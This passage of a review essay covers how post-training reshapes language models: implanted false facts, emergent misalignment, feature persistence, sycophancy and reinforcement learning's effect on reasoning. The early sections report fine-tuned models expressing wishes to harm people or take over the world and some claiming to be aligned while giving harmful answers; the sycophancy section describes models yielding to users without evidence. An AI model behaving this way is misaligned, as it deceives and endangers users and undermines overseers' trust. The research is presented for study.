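Implanting a false fact doesn't necessarily erase the true one. Slocum and colleagues challenged the implanted facts by changing the prompt, not the weights, so their tests can't show whether retraining would bring back the old answer. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that it might, since retraining largely reversed the effect of training on wrong answers. But they used short statements instead of thousands of varied documents, and nobody seems to have applied their retraining test to a fact implanted by the more thorough document method.

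### When narrow training changes a model's character

A little training can change a model's traits a surprising amount. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

This result could simply mean that traits are easy to alter. Post-training had made the model helpful, a small amount of further training made it malicious, and pretraining fixed neither trait. On this reading, a developer shouldn't expect any disposition to last unless later training maintains it.

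Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a different reading in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, so it has to represent what they are like. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the model more likely to respond as a malicious character would.

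Bayes' rule shows why a few examples might be enough. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the assistant is malicious, and a malicious assistant is 20 times as likely as a helpful one to write a given piece of insecure code. Three independent examples multiply the odds by 20³, or 8,000, which raises the probability of malice to about 89%. Real training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, and Marks and colleagues consider the claim that it does too strong for the evidence.

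#### Evidence for selection

The calculation does explain why training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious when the user's request in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code. A helpful assistant would also comply with such a request, so the code is no longer evidence of malice, and the factor of 20 falls to about 1. If the broad change came only from practice at writing bad code, the wording of the request shouldn't matter so much.

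In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many features. Fine-tuning on bad behaviour strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Artificially strengthening single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of their answers, and adjusting such features in misaligned models brought the rate of misbehaviour almost back to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million documents from a pretraining corpus for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

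The artificial changes show that the features affect behaviour. The search is weaker evidence of where they came from, since a feature that represents villainy would respond to stories about villains whether or not those stories had created it. Marks and colleagues also caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later, in which case researchers would find a disproportionate number of inherited ones.

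#### Evidence that selection is not the whole account

If fine-tuning selected a single malicious character, that character should be fairly consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of bad behaviour, such as insecure code and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A malicious character that lies about its intentions could produce the second pattern, but the single-character account predicts less if it can explain both patterns so easily.

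*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that narrow fine-tuning also damages a model's general ability to portray characters. After training on harmful data, models playing the same character answered repeated questions less consistently. The training seems more likely to have altered what the models learned in pretraining than to have selected among intact characters.

After post-training, the assistant's preferences may also affect the model's predictions of what someone else would write. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss decided whether the user would give it a harmless problem about dice or a harmful request, and had the model continue the message rather than reply to it. In one version, the model gave the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The base model usually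 treated the two results as about equally likely.

#### What would tell the readings apart

The two readings are partly compatible, because switching between characters could take little training even if the range of characters is hard to change. They differ on how much the training corpus should matter. If fine-tuning selects a learned character, narrow training should have different broad effects in models whose corpora contain different characters, whereas those effects should depend little on the corpus if traits are merely easy to alter.

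Tice and colleagues came close to such a test when they fine-tuned models trained on different corpora on bad advice. The choice of corpus made no consistent difference, which counts against the idea that stories about bad AI cause the effect. But the corpora differed in their text about AI, and all of them still contained human villains, cheats and liars that fine-tuning could select.

A better experiment would change which traits go together in the pretraining text. Researchers could pretrain one model on text in which people who write insecure code are otherwise kind, and another on text in which they are malicious, then fine-tune both on the same insecure code. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic that points towards selection. They studied models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and became more generally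 misaligned. Training on documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad character eliminated the wider misalignment.

The base model's influence can also be seen without a new corpus. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how well it behaved on them afterwards. This shows that the model's state before fine-tuning matters, but not that it matters because the model contains distinct characters.

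Researchers could extend Deeb and Roger's method by training a misaligned model on good answers in one area, such as medicine, and measuring its behaviour in others. They would need to give the same training to a base model that had never been trained as an assistant. If good behaviour appeared much faster and more broadly in the misaligned model than in the base model, the misaligned model's earlier character must have survived the narrow fine-tuning that made it misaligned.

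## Comparing internal representations before and after post-training

Retraining reveals hidden knowledge by bringing it back, but researchers can also look for it directly by comparing a model's internal activity before and after post-training. If post-training mostly changes how a model uses the features it learned in pretraining, then part of the model's structure is fixed when it is built, even where its behaviour can still change.

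Each layer of a transformer computes a list of numbers for every token in a prompt, with about 4,000 numbers per list in a model with 7 billion weights. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space where a feature often corresponds to a direction. French text, for example, lies further along some direction than English text. A post-trained model starts from the base model's weights, and its directions usually stay close enough to the original ones that researchers can compare them directly.

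### Three ways to compare two models

Probes, the simple classifiers that Allen-Zhu and Li used on invented biographies, predict a property from a model's internal activity. If a probe trained on the base model also works on the post-trained model, both models probably represent the property in about the same direction. But the model may not use the information the probe detects. A simple probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

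Activation patching tests whether a model's internal activity affects its answer. A researcher runs one model on a prompt, saves its activity at a chosen layer and chosen tokens, and copies that activity into the other model as it processes the same prompt. If the second model then answers as the first would, the copied activity accounts for the difference between their answers. However, activity at any layer includes the results of all the layers below it, so patching can locate a difference at that layer but can't identify the computation that produced it. The patched model can also behave unlike either original.

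Both methods need a researcher who already has a property or a behaviour in mind. A sparse autoencoder instead compiles its own dictionary of features. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the activity from a few entries in a long list of directions:

activity ≈ f1 × d1 + f2 × d2 + f3 × d3 + …

Each d is a direction and each f is its strength on the current token, with nearly all strengths at zero. People interpret a direction by reading the texts on which its strength is highest. A crosscoder decomposes the activations of two models at once, using one set of strengths for both but separate directions for each. If a feature's direction has nearly zero length in the base model but not in the post-trained one, post-training seems to have created the feature.

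Dictionaries leave part of the activity unexplained, and they tend to capture directions that account for much of its variation, whether or not those directions affect the model's answer. Crosscoder training also penalises feature strength, so a crosscoder may omit a feature from one model's list because it is weak there, which makes it look new in the other model.

### Early evidence that features carry over

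Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking with a task in which a model reads which object is in which of several boxes and then names the contents of one box. They traced this skill in a Llama model to a small group of attention heads. Fine-tuned versions of the model did the task better but used essentially the same heads. Copying activity from the fine-tuned models into the base model improved its performance, so fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already built.

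Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on base models and applied them, unchanged, to the chat versions. The autoencoders usually reconstructed the chat models' activations well, which suggests that most of them still lay along directions learned from the base models. This is a weak test for small additions, because a new feature that is active on one token in 10,000 would barely affect the average error.

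Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024) examined a small GPT-2 model after preference training against toxic language. The internal directions that promoted toxic words were almost unchanged. Training had shifted the model's activity slightly so that it no longer triggered those directions. The researchers could make the model toxic again by making the directions easier to trigger, so its capacity for toxic output had survived the training.

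Minder and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to look for what chat training adds. They found that the usual way of training a crosscoder labels many features as new even though the base model also has them. After they corrected for this, some features specific to the chat model remained, including several related to refusing requests. Much of what chat training adds seems to be active at the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Ordinary web text doesn't contain those markers, so a comparison on it would miss many of the additions.

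None of these four studies examined a model trained to reason at length. Post-training raises such models' scores far more than it raised those of early chat models.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reasoning models have new skills or make better use of old ones. It uses a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution and a reasoning model determines when to intervene.

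They first used a sparse autoencoder with very few features to sort about 430,000 sentences from reasoning models' solutions into categories, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each category, they then searched for a steering vector, a direction that makes the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model wrote next when a program adds it to the base model's activity. While the hybrid works on a problem, the reasoning model reads the unfinished solution, the sparse autoencoder classifies its activity, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model. None of the base model's weights change. The result is

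share of the gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

where each term is the accuracy of that model.

The 2025 version of the paper reported that the hybrid recovered up to 91% of the gap while steering only 12% of tokens. In a 2026 revision, the hybrid recovered an average of 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, while steering about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's written solutions, it recovered only about 8% on average, and in several cases steering made the base model slightly worse.

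The cleanest comparison involves three reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. GSM8K tests school arithmetic, and MATH500 contains harder problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered on GSM8K | Gap recovered on MATH500 | Tokens steered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 32% | 15% | 23% |
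| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% | 23% |

All three reasoning models scored between 95% and 99% on both tests, so the differences in recovery don't come from differences in final ability. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation also changes the steps themselves. They concede that their vectors may be worse at capturing what a model learns through imitation.

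A signal to check a result helps little if the model can't check results, so a high recovery is good evidence that the base model could already do the step. Control experiments on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning support this. The full method recovered about 77% of their gaps. Choosing the category at random cut that to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model.

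The experiment is weaker evidence of what the base model could do unaided, because the reasoning model chooses every category and influences how strongly the program applies each vector. The gap between the two models also depends on how the researchers run and grade the base model. Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% on GSM8K in the 2025 version and about 70% in the revision. Some of the improvement from steering may therefore have come from finishing answers properly rather than from reasoning better. For Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model trained from it by imitation, recovery on GSM8K fell from 56% to −3% between the two versions.

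*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* also finds that about 8% of the words accounted for most of the gap between a small base model and a stronger reasoning model. These words tended to come early in the answer, where the model was choosing an approach and was least certain what to write. A difference in so few words can still be important, just as a student who can do every calculation in a proof but never thinks of the right first step is missing an important skill.

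### When the answer doesn't use what the model represents

Post-training can also change how a model uses a feature in ways nobody intended. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied this with the task of judging from a text itself whether a person or an AI wrote it. The study compared six open base models of 4 to 12 billion weights with their post-trained versions. The texts were in German and included textbook summaries, along with private chat messages and local newspaper articles that the models had almost certainly never seen.

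Each model received a text and a question about who wrote it. The score was the log-probability of answering "AI" minus that of answering "human". Laubrock then calculated sensitivity, a measure from psychology:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and z converts that chance into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. d′ is 0 if the model orders 50% of such pairs correctly, 1 at 76%, and −1 at 24%. A uniform lean towards "human" doesn't change d′, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves their order unchanged.

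Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well. The probes therefore show that the models contained information distinguishing the two kinds of text, but not that they represented anything beyond differences in vocabulary.

The models' own answers were mostly close to chance, and some ordered the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made them worse on average. With the same prompt before and after, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34, enough to reduce the share of pairs a model orders correctly from 50% to about 40%. The size of the change varied considerably with the model, the type of text and the wording of the question. Adding 16 labelled examples to the prompt improved many of the models, but the post-trained ones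 still did worse than their base models.

#### Where the change lies

Probes trained on a base model worked almost as well on its post-trained version when applied to activations over the text itself. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, their d′ fell by 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper layers. This suggests that the models still represented the text as before but used that representation differently to produce an answer.

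Patching supports this for the middle of the network. In Apertus, a Swiss open model with 32 layers, supervised fine-tuning lowered d′ on the textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. When Laubrock copied the base model's activations on the text into the fine-tuned model at layer 16, d′ stayed near zero, at −0.11. Copying the activations on the question that followed the text raised d′ to 0.41, almost the base model's level.

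The results for the lower layers were less consistent. Between layers 4 and 12, the base model's activity over the text restored 30% to 64% of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2. Fine-tuning had therefore also changed how Apertus processes the text. Swapping whole layers also suggested a change in the early layers. Apertus had a d′ of −0.50 when its first eight layers came from the fine-tuned model and the other 24 from the base model. This is well below the d′ of either original model, so combining layers from the two models caused some of the effect.

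#### A judgment that post-training repaired

Laubrock also tested whether models could tell true statements containing "not" from false ones, using examples such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In both OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly before and after post-training. The base models' answers were much less accurate, with a d′ of 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus, against a maximum of 4.54. Supervised fine-tuning raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly.

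Patching showed that fine-tuning had changed the representation, even though probes scored perfectly both before and after it. At layer 12, copying only the activations at the statement's tokens from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement. The base model's upper layers could evidently use a negated statement well once the lower layers encoded it differently. In Apertus, the same kind of copying transferred at most 23%, and most of the improvement came from activations after the statement.

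In both base models, a probe trained on plain statements and then applied to negated ones labelled the true ones false and the false ones true, as if the direction it had found represented whether the city and country belong together, regardless of "not". After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe labelled negated statements correctly. This suggests that the information was present throughout but fine-tuning changed its arrangement, which a probe trained afresh on each model can't detect.

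#### How little training it takes

Laubrock tested what determines the direction of such changes by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in some versions, also on 1,994 judgments about who had written a news text. The table shows the resulting d′.

| Test texts | No judgments added | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News similar to the training texts | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
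| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Fine-tuning on about 2,000 correct examples was enough to make the model answer using information it already represented. Probes showed almost no change in the model's internal activity when it processed the texts. The training made answers worse on chat messages because the features that distinguish AI-written news lead to the wrong answer for chats. A probe trained on the base model's activity for news made the same mistake, and its scores on individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the fine-tuned models' answers. With random labels, the correlation was 0.04.

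This is strong evidence that a small amount of training can determine how a model uses existing features. It doesn't explain why real post-training made these judgments worse, because the version trained only on ordinary conversations didn't reproduce the decline. That version used a low-rank method and about 2% of the conversations in OLMo 2's official fine-tuning.

### Which questions a model gives way on

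Post-training can also change where a behaviour occurs while leaving the average similar. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, show this for sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who disagrees but offers no new evidence. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. Each lineage is the series of models that leads from early pretraining to one release.

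In each trial, the model reads a short account and has to say whether the narrator acted wrongly. In one, someone bakes cookies with peanuts for a friend who has a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable", so that every checkpoint has the same answer to defend. The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The amount of yielding is

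P(model switches after disagreement) − P(model switches after a neutral remark)

averaged over both first verdicts and 240 accounts. The neutral remark is needed because models often switch without any pressure. At one point in OLMo 3's pretraining, the smaller model did so 46% of the time.

Most lineages were already sycophantic before post-training. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, sycophancy jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix. Post-training then raised it in some lineages and lowered it in others, with a median change of 0.11. A general tendency toward sycophancy therefore doesn't have to come from preference training, which people often blame for it.

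#### Predicting the final pattern

Huang and Cai then looked at how much each checkpoint gave way on each account, and whether that pattern predicted the released model's pattern. Two models might look alike only because both are unsure about the same accounts and switch on them even without pressure. To exclude this, the researchers predicted the released model's pattern twice. One prediction used only the checkpoint's answers without pressure, and the other added its responses to pressure. The measure is

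I = 1 − (error with responses to pressure added / error without them)

calculated on accounts left out of the fitting. If the squared errors add up to 100 without the responses to pressure and 97 with them, I is 0.03. For the released model itself, I is 1.

Across 29 lineages, the median value of I for the base model was 0.03, and the highest was 0.31. The pattern formed mainly during post-training. In the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, for example, the value of I was 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.91 after preference training. A sibling model, made by other developers from the same base, was a poor predictor. For Tülu 3 8B, using the checkpoint from its own preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a sibling removed 19%. In two models built on Llama 3.1 8B, disagreement raised the chance of switching on the account about the peanuts from 12% to 94% in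 one and only from 49% to 60% in the other.

The figure of 0.03 excludes whatever the answers without pressure can predict, and within a single model those answers explained a median of 71% of the variation in how accounts responded to a stated opinion. The figure therefore doesn't show that a base model's behaviour reveals nothing about the released model. Huang and Cai also had only one training run per lineage. Repeating the same post-training with a different random seed might have produced a model that gave way on different accounts, in which case part of the pattern would be due to chance rather than the choice of data.

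Models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model were an exception. For five such versions of Olmo 3, the base model's I was between 0.33 and 0.94 on a measure that combined several kinds of pressure. In the steering experiments, reinforcement learning alone also preserved more of the base model than imitation did. The reason could be the training method or just the amount of change, since reinforcement learning often alters far fewer weights.

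#### What the internal activity adds

Because behaviour may not reveal everything a base model contributes, Huang and Cai added a simple readout of internal activity to the prediction. The base model's activity removed a further 7% of the error for two released models built from the smaller Olmo 3 base model, and 17% to 18% for two built from the larger one. Activity from unrelated lineages removed at most 3% to 11%, so only part of the gain is specific to the base model. The base models contained some information about the eventual pattern that their answers didn't show, but the released model's own earlier post-training checkpoints still predicted it best.

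The choice of checkpoint matters when testing a model before release. For Tülu 3 70B, Huang and Cai listed the 20% of accounts on which each checkpoint yielded most. The list from the preference-training checkpoint was 90% correct for the released model, compared with 50% for the list from a sibling model.

### The overall spread of a model's activity

All of these comparisons concern particular features or behaviours. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured instead how many directions a model uses overall. They ran many texts through each checkpoint, recorded the last layer's activity at the final token, and calculated what share of the variation lay along each of a set of independent directions. With p1, p2 and so on for these shares,

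effective rank = exp(−(p1 × ln p1 + p2 × ln p2 + …))

If the activity varies equally along four directions, each share is 25% and the effective rank is 4. If one direction accounts for 70% of the variation and the other three for 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6. With shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, it is about 1.2, even though the activity still varies along all four directions.

In OLMo and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, effective rank went through three phases during pretraining:

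- It collapsed at the very start, while the learning rate was still rising. Models at this point produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt.
- It then grew two- or threefold. Towards the end of this phase, the models' predictions agreed most closely with counts of short word sequences in the corpus.
- After that it fell again as the activity became concentrated along the strongest directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, came in this phase.

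OLMo 2 went through further rounds of expansion and contraction later in pretraining. The loss fell steadily throughout, so these changes did not show up in it.

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear network. The final contraction disappeared when all tokens were equally common, or when the network had as many dimensions as tokens. Real language models are trained on text with very uneven token frequencies and have far fewer dimensions than tokens, so the phases probably result from next-token prediction in general rather than from a particular corpus.

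#### Opposite effects of later training

Post-training changed the spread of activity again. In Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model built on Llama 3.1, effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell during reinforcement learning. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model did better on a mathematics competition than the version it started from when both had 16 attempts per problem, but worse with 256. Li and colleagues suggest that concentrating the activity makes rewarded solutions more reliable and narrows the range of solutions the model tries.

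They describe their findings as mainly correlational. The post-training results come from one lineage in which reinforcement learning always came last, so the same training might affect a model differently if it had not been through the earlier stages.

Effective rank also can't show whether features have survived, because it wouldn't change if training replaced every direction with a different one of the same strength. Weak directions can matter too. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on science questions fell from 97.0% to 15.5%, but it was 96.6% when they removed those ten and kept all the others. Dictionaries that favour strong directions could therefore miss changes in weak ones that the model depends on.

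### Are shared features a fixed structure?

The evidence that representations persist through post-training is strongest for those of the text a model is reading. Dictionaries and probes trained on base models usually still work on these representations after post-training, so in practice they are fixed. Steering also shows that some base models can already perform many of the steps that reasoning models use.

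Features that survive post-training aren't necessarily hard to change. In most of these studies, the developers had no reason to alter them. A model that has to answer questions in French still needs to recognise French, so the survival of that feature doesn't show how hard it would be to train away. The unlearning experiments are a stronger test, and the old structure often survived them, as the bilingual network's quick relearning of Korean showed. These experiments support the claim that some features are hard to remove, which comparing models before and after ordinary training can't establish.

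"Same features, different use" is also imprecise, because whether two models share a feature depends on the layer, the tokens and the tool used to compare them. In OLMo 2, probes could read the truth of a negated statement perfectly both before and after fine-tuning, but the model's encoding of the statement changed enough to account for most of the improvement. Comparing only the probes' scores would suggest a new use of an old feature, while comparing the activity at layer 12 would suggest a new representation.

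How a model uses a feature often matters more to a developer than whether the model has it. Any model that gives in when a user disagrees must represent that disagreement in some form. Which questions it gives in on depends mostly on later training, and an auditor needs to know which ones they are. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training adds little beyond format and style, may therefore be roughly right about which features a model has but still misleading about how it behaves.

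A developer might train a probe on the base model to monitor for signs of deception or other unwanted behaviour, then keep using it after each round of post-training. Laubrock's results suggest that this could work if the probe reads the activity over the user's text, but that a probe reading the activity where the answer forms would need retraining, because post-training changes the model most there.

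## Testing what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add to a base model

Zhou and colleagues (2023) turned a base model into a good instruction follower by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples. In *LIMA*, they introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If they are right, a developer who wants a more capable model has to pretrain a better one. Researchers have tested the claim by measuring how much fine-tuning a skill needs and by checking which problems a model can solve before and after reinforcement learning.

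### How much fine-tuning a skill needs

If fine-tuning taught only format, scores should stop rising after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models with fewer than 10 billion weights on increasing numbers of examples, and scores on tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning kept going up. They followed a power law,

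score ∝ D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples and b is a constant. If b were 10, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 10^0.1, or 1.26. A model that scored 30% after 100 examples would score 38% after 1,000 and 48% after 10,000. The law can't hold indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%.

An error analysis in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found that the models' style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, as Zhou and colleagues would predict, but their reasoning kept improving with more data. The paper also reports that training a model to reason can help it use knowledge from after its pretraining cutoff.

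A slow rise in scores doesn't refute the hypothesis, which includes no estimate of how many examples it takes to bring out an ability. The models might have learned new reasoning from the worked solutions, or learned to reliably use abilities they already had.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues try to make the claim precise. They define the complexity of a task as

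C(T, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

and write C(T, δ | θ) for the same length when the program can also use a model with weights θ. A program that solves 90% of school arithmetic problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it has to understand English as well as do sums. With a good model available, the program might need little more than a prompt. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one. This puts several older arguments on one scale, since researchers can count the bits in a prompt, in a set of fine-tuning examples or in a few changed weights.

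The team tested SmolLM3 and both sizes of Olmo 3 on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training cut the program length needed for the same performance by several orders of magnitude. By this measure, pretraining makes the performance attainable, and post-training supplies much of what a user would otherwise have to add.

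Nobody can compute the shortest program, so every measured length is only an upper limit. The length also leaves out the work of finding the program. A thousand examples count the same whether someone chose them in an afternoon or searched for them for months. A short length therefore shows that a little information can unlock a skill, but a developer may still need a lot of work to find that information.

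### Sampling hundreds of answers

Fine-tuning examples contain solutions, so it is hard to tell whether a model learned something from them or already knew it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns only from its own attempts. If this training only makes some of the base model's occasional successes more common, the base model should match the trained model when given enough attempts.

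Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of samples and problem B in 1%, and reinforcement learning raises A to 60% but lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 256 samples per problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%. The trained model still solves only A, so its average is 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this kind of reversal. Their trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the hundreds. Yue and colleagues also counted the problems that the trained model solved and the base model did not. Yang (2026) reports in *What Outcome RL Buys* that these made up 0–1% of the problems in MATH500 and in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition,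 with up to 1,024 samples per problem.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They drew 512 samples per problem from each model and calculated pass@k as a percentage.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
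| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

At k = 256, the two models in the smaller pair score about the same, since the 0.2-point difference is less than one problem out of 120. The base models were still improving faster, though, so they would probably have scored higher than their counterparts with more samples.

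The reversal doesn't happen every time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares pass@256 in five models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. The average fell by only 0.5 points, but some individual scores rose or fell by much more. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500, while Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on the 2025 AIME.

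#### Lucky guesses

The usual objection to this test is that a large k rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random would have a pass@256 of 1 − 0.999^256, or 23%, and a pass@1,024 of 64%. A model's guesses are more likely to be right than random ones, because even a failed solution often narrows the range of plausible answers.

Guessing helps the base model more than the trained one because the base model's answers vary more. In 16 attempts, Zhang and colleagues' smaller base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers per problem, against 8.0 after reinforcement learning. Some of the base model's success when given many attempts may therefore come from wrong reasoning that happens to end in the right number. Cai and colleagues cite work that also takes the reasoning into account, and its conclusions are more favourable to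 reinforcement learning. Guessing is a smaller problem on MATH500, where many answers are fractions or formulas.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang studied what lies behind gains at k = 1, the score that developers usually report. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and testers cut them off at a fixed budget. An answer that is cut off counts as wrong, so pass@1 can rise because a model reasons better or because it stops in time. Yang therefore splits the change in pass@1 into three parts. The first two are

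finishing = change in share finished × trained model's accuracy on finished answers

reliability = starting model's share finished × change in accuracy on finished answers

Suppose the starting model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, for a pass@1 of 40%. After reinforcement learning, it finishes 80% and gets 85% of those right, for a pass@1 of 68%. Finishing more answers accounts for 0.30 × 0.85, or 25.5 points, of the 28-point gain, and greater reliability on finished answers accounts for 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5 points. The split depends a little on the order of calculation, since using the starting model's accuracy (0.30 × 0.80) and the trained model's share finished (0.80 × 0.05) would give 24 and 4 points.

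The third part, reach, covers problems that one model can't solve. Yang counts a problem as unsolved if a model finishes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong. Suppose the starting model leaves 10 of 100 problems unsolved, and the trained model gets 20% of its attempts at them right. This adds 2 points to pass@1 over the whole set. If the trained model leaves five other problems unsolved, and the starting model gets 20% of its attempts at those right, this subtracts 1 point. Reach is then 1 point. The subtraction allows for chance, because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will still fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Yang calculates finishing and reliability on the problems the starting model didn't leave unsolved, then adds the subtracted point back to reliability so that the three parts sum to the whole change.

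#### What the split showed

Yang applied this to 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, each paired with the model its developers had started from. The tests were 300 physics problems, 671 harder ones, MATH-500 and 276 recent math contest problems.

With budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing the answer accounted for 82% of the combined change in finishing and reliability, counting losses as well as gains. The share was 71% on physics and 92% on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning gives no reward for an unfinished answer, however good its reasoning, so a model trained with a low token limit learns to finish within it. Models trained with a high limit often learned to write more and then did worse on a small budget.

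An unfinished answer might also mean that the model didn't know how to solve the problem. To check, Yang selected problems on which the trained models had finished more often and scored higher than the starting models when limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, then gave the starting models 64,000 tokens. On the problems selected at 4,000 tokens, the starting models' score rose from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68%. On those selected at 8,000, it rose from 38% to 59%, closing most of the gap with the trained models' 65%.

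The results changed when Yang used the token limit from each model's own training. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers, which left little room for finishing to improve. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing added 0.2. In the other four pairs, finishing added 7.8 points and reliability 0.2. Across all 20 pairs, finishing added an average of 1.7 points, reliability 2.6 and reach 0.3.

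Yang then examined whether greater reliability came from new reasoning steps. For 40 problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts, a language model compared a successful answer from the trained model with a failed one from the starting model. It identified 26 decisive steps, and a second search found all of them in the starting model's other answers. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step even in wrong answers but hadn't carried it through.

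Reach was at most 2.1 points on each of the four sets. Problems that only the trained model solved were no more common than problems that only the starting model solved. On physics at 16,000 tokens, the trained model alone solved 392 and the starting model alone solved 457. Yang followed up 121 of the trained models' apparent wins. The starting models solved 87 of them in 56 further samples, 22 did not recur when Yang generated new answers, and nine were due to the form of the answer. Three wins remained, and a check of 23 more at the training limits added two.

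#### What the split leaves open

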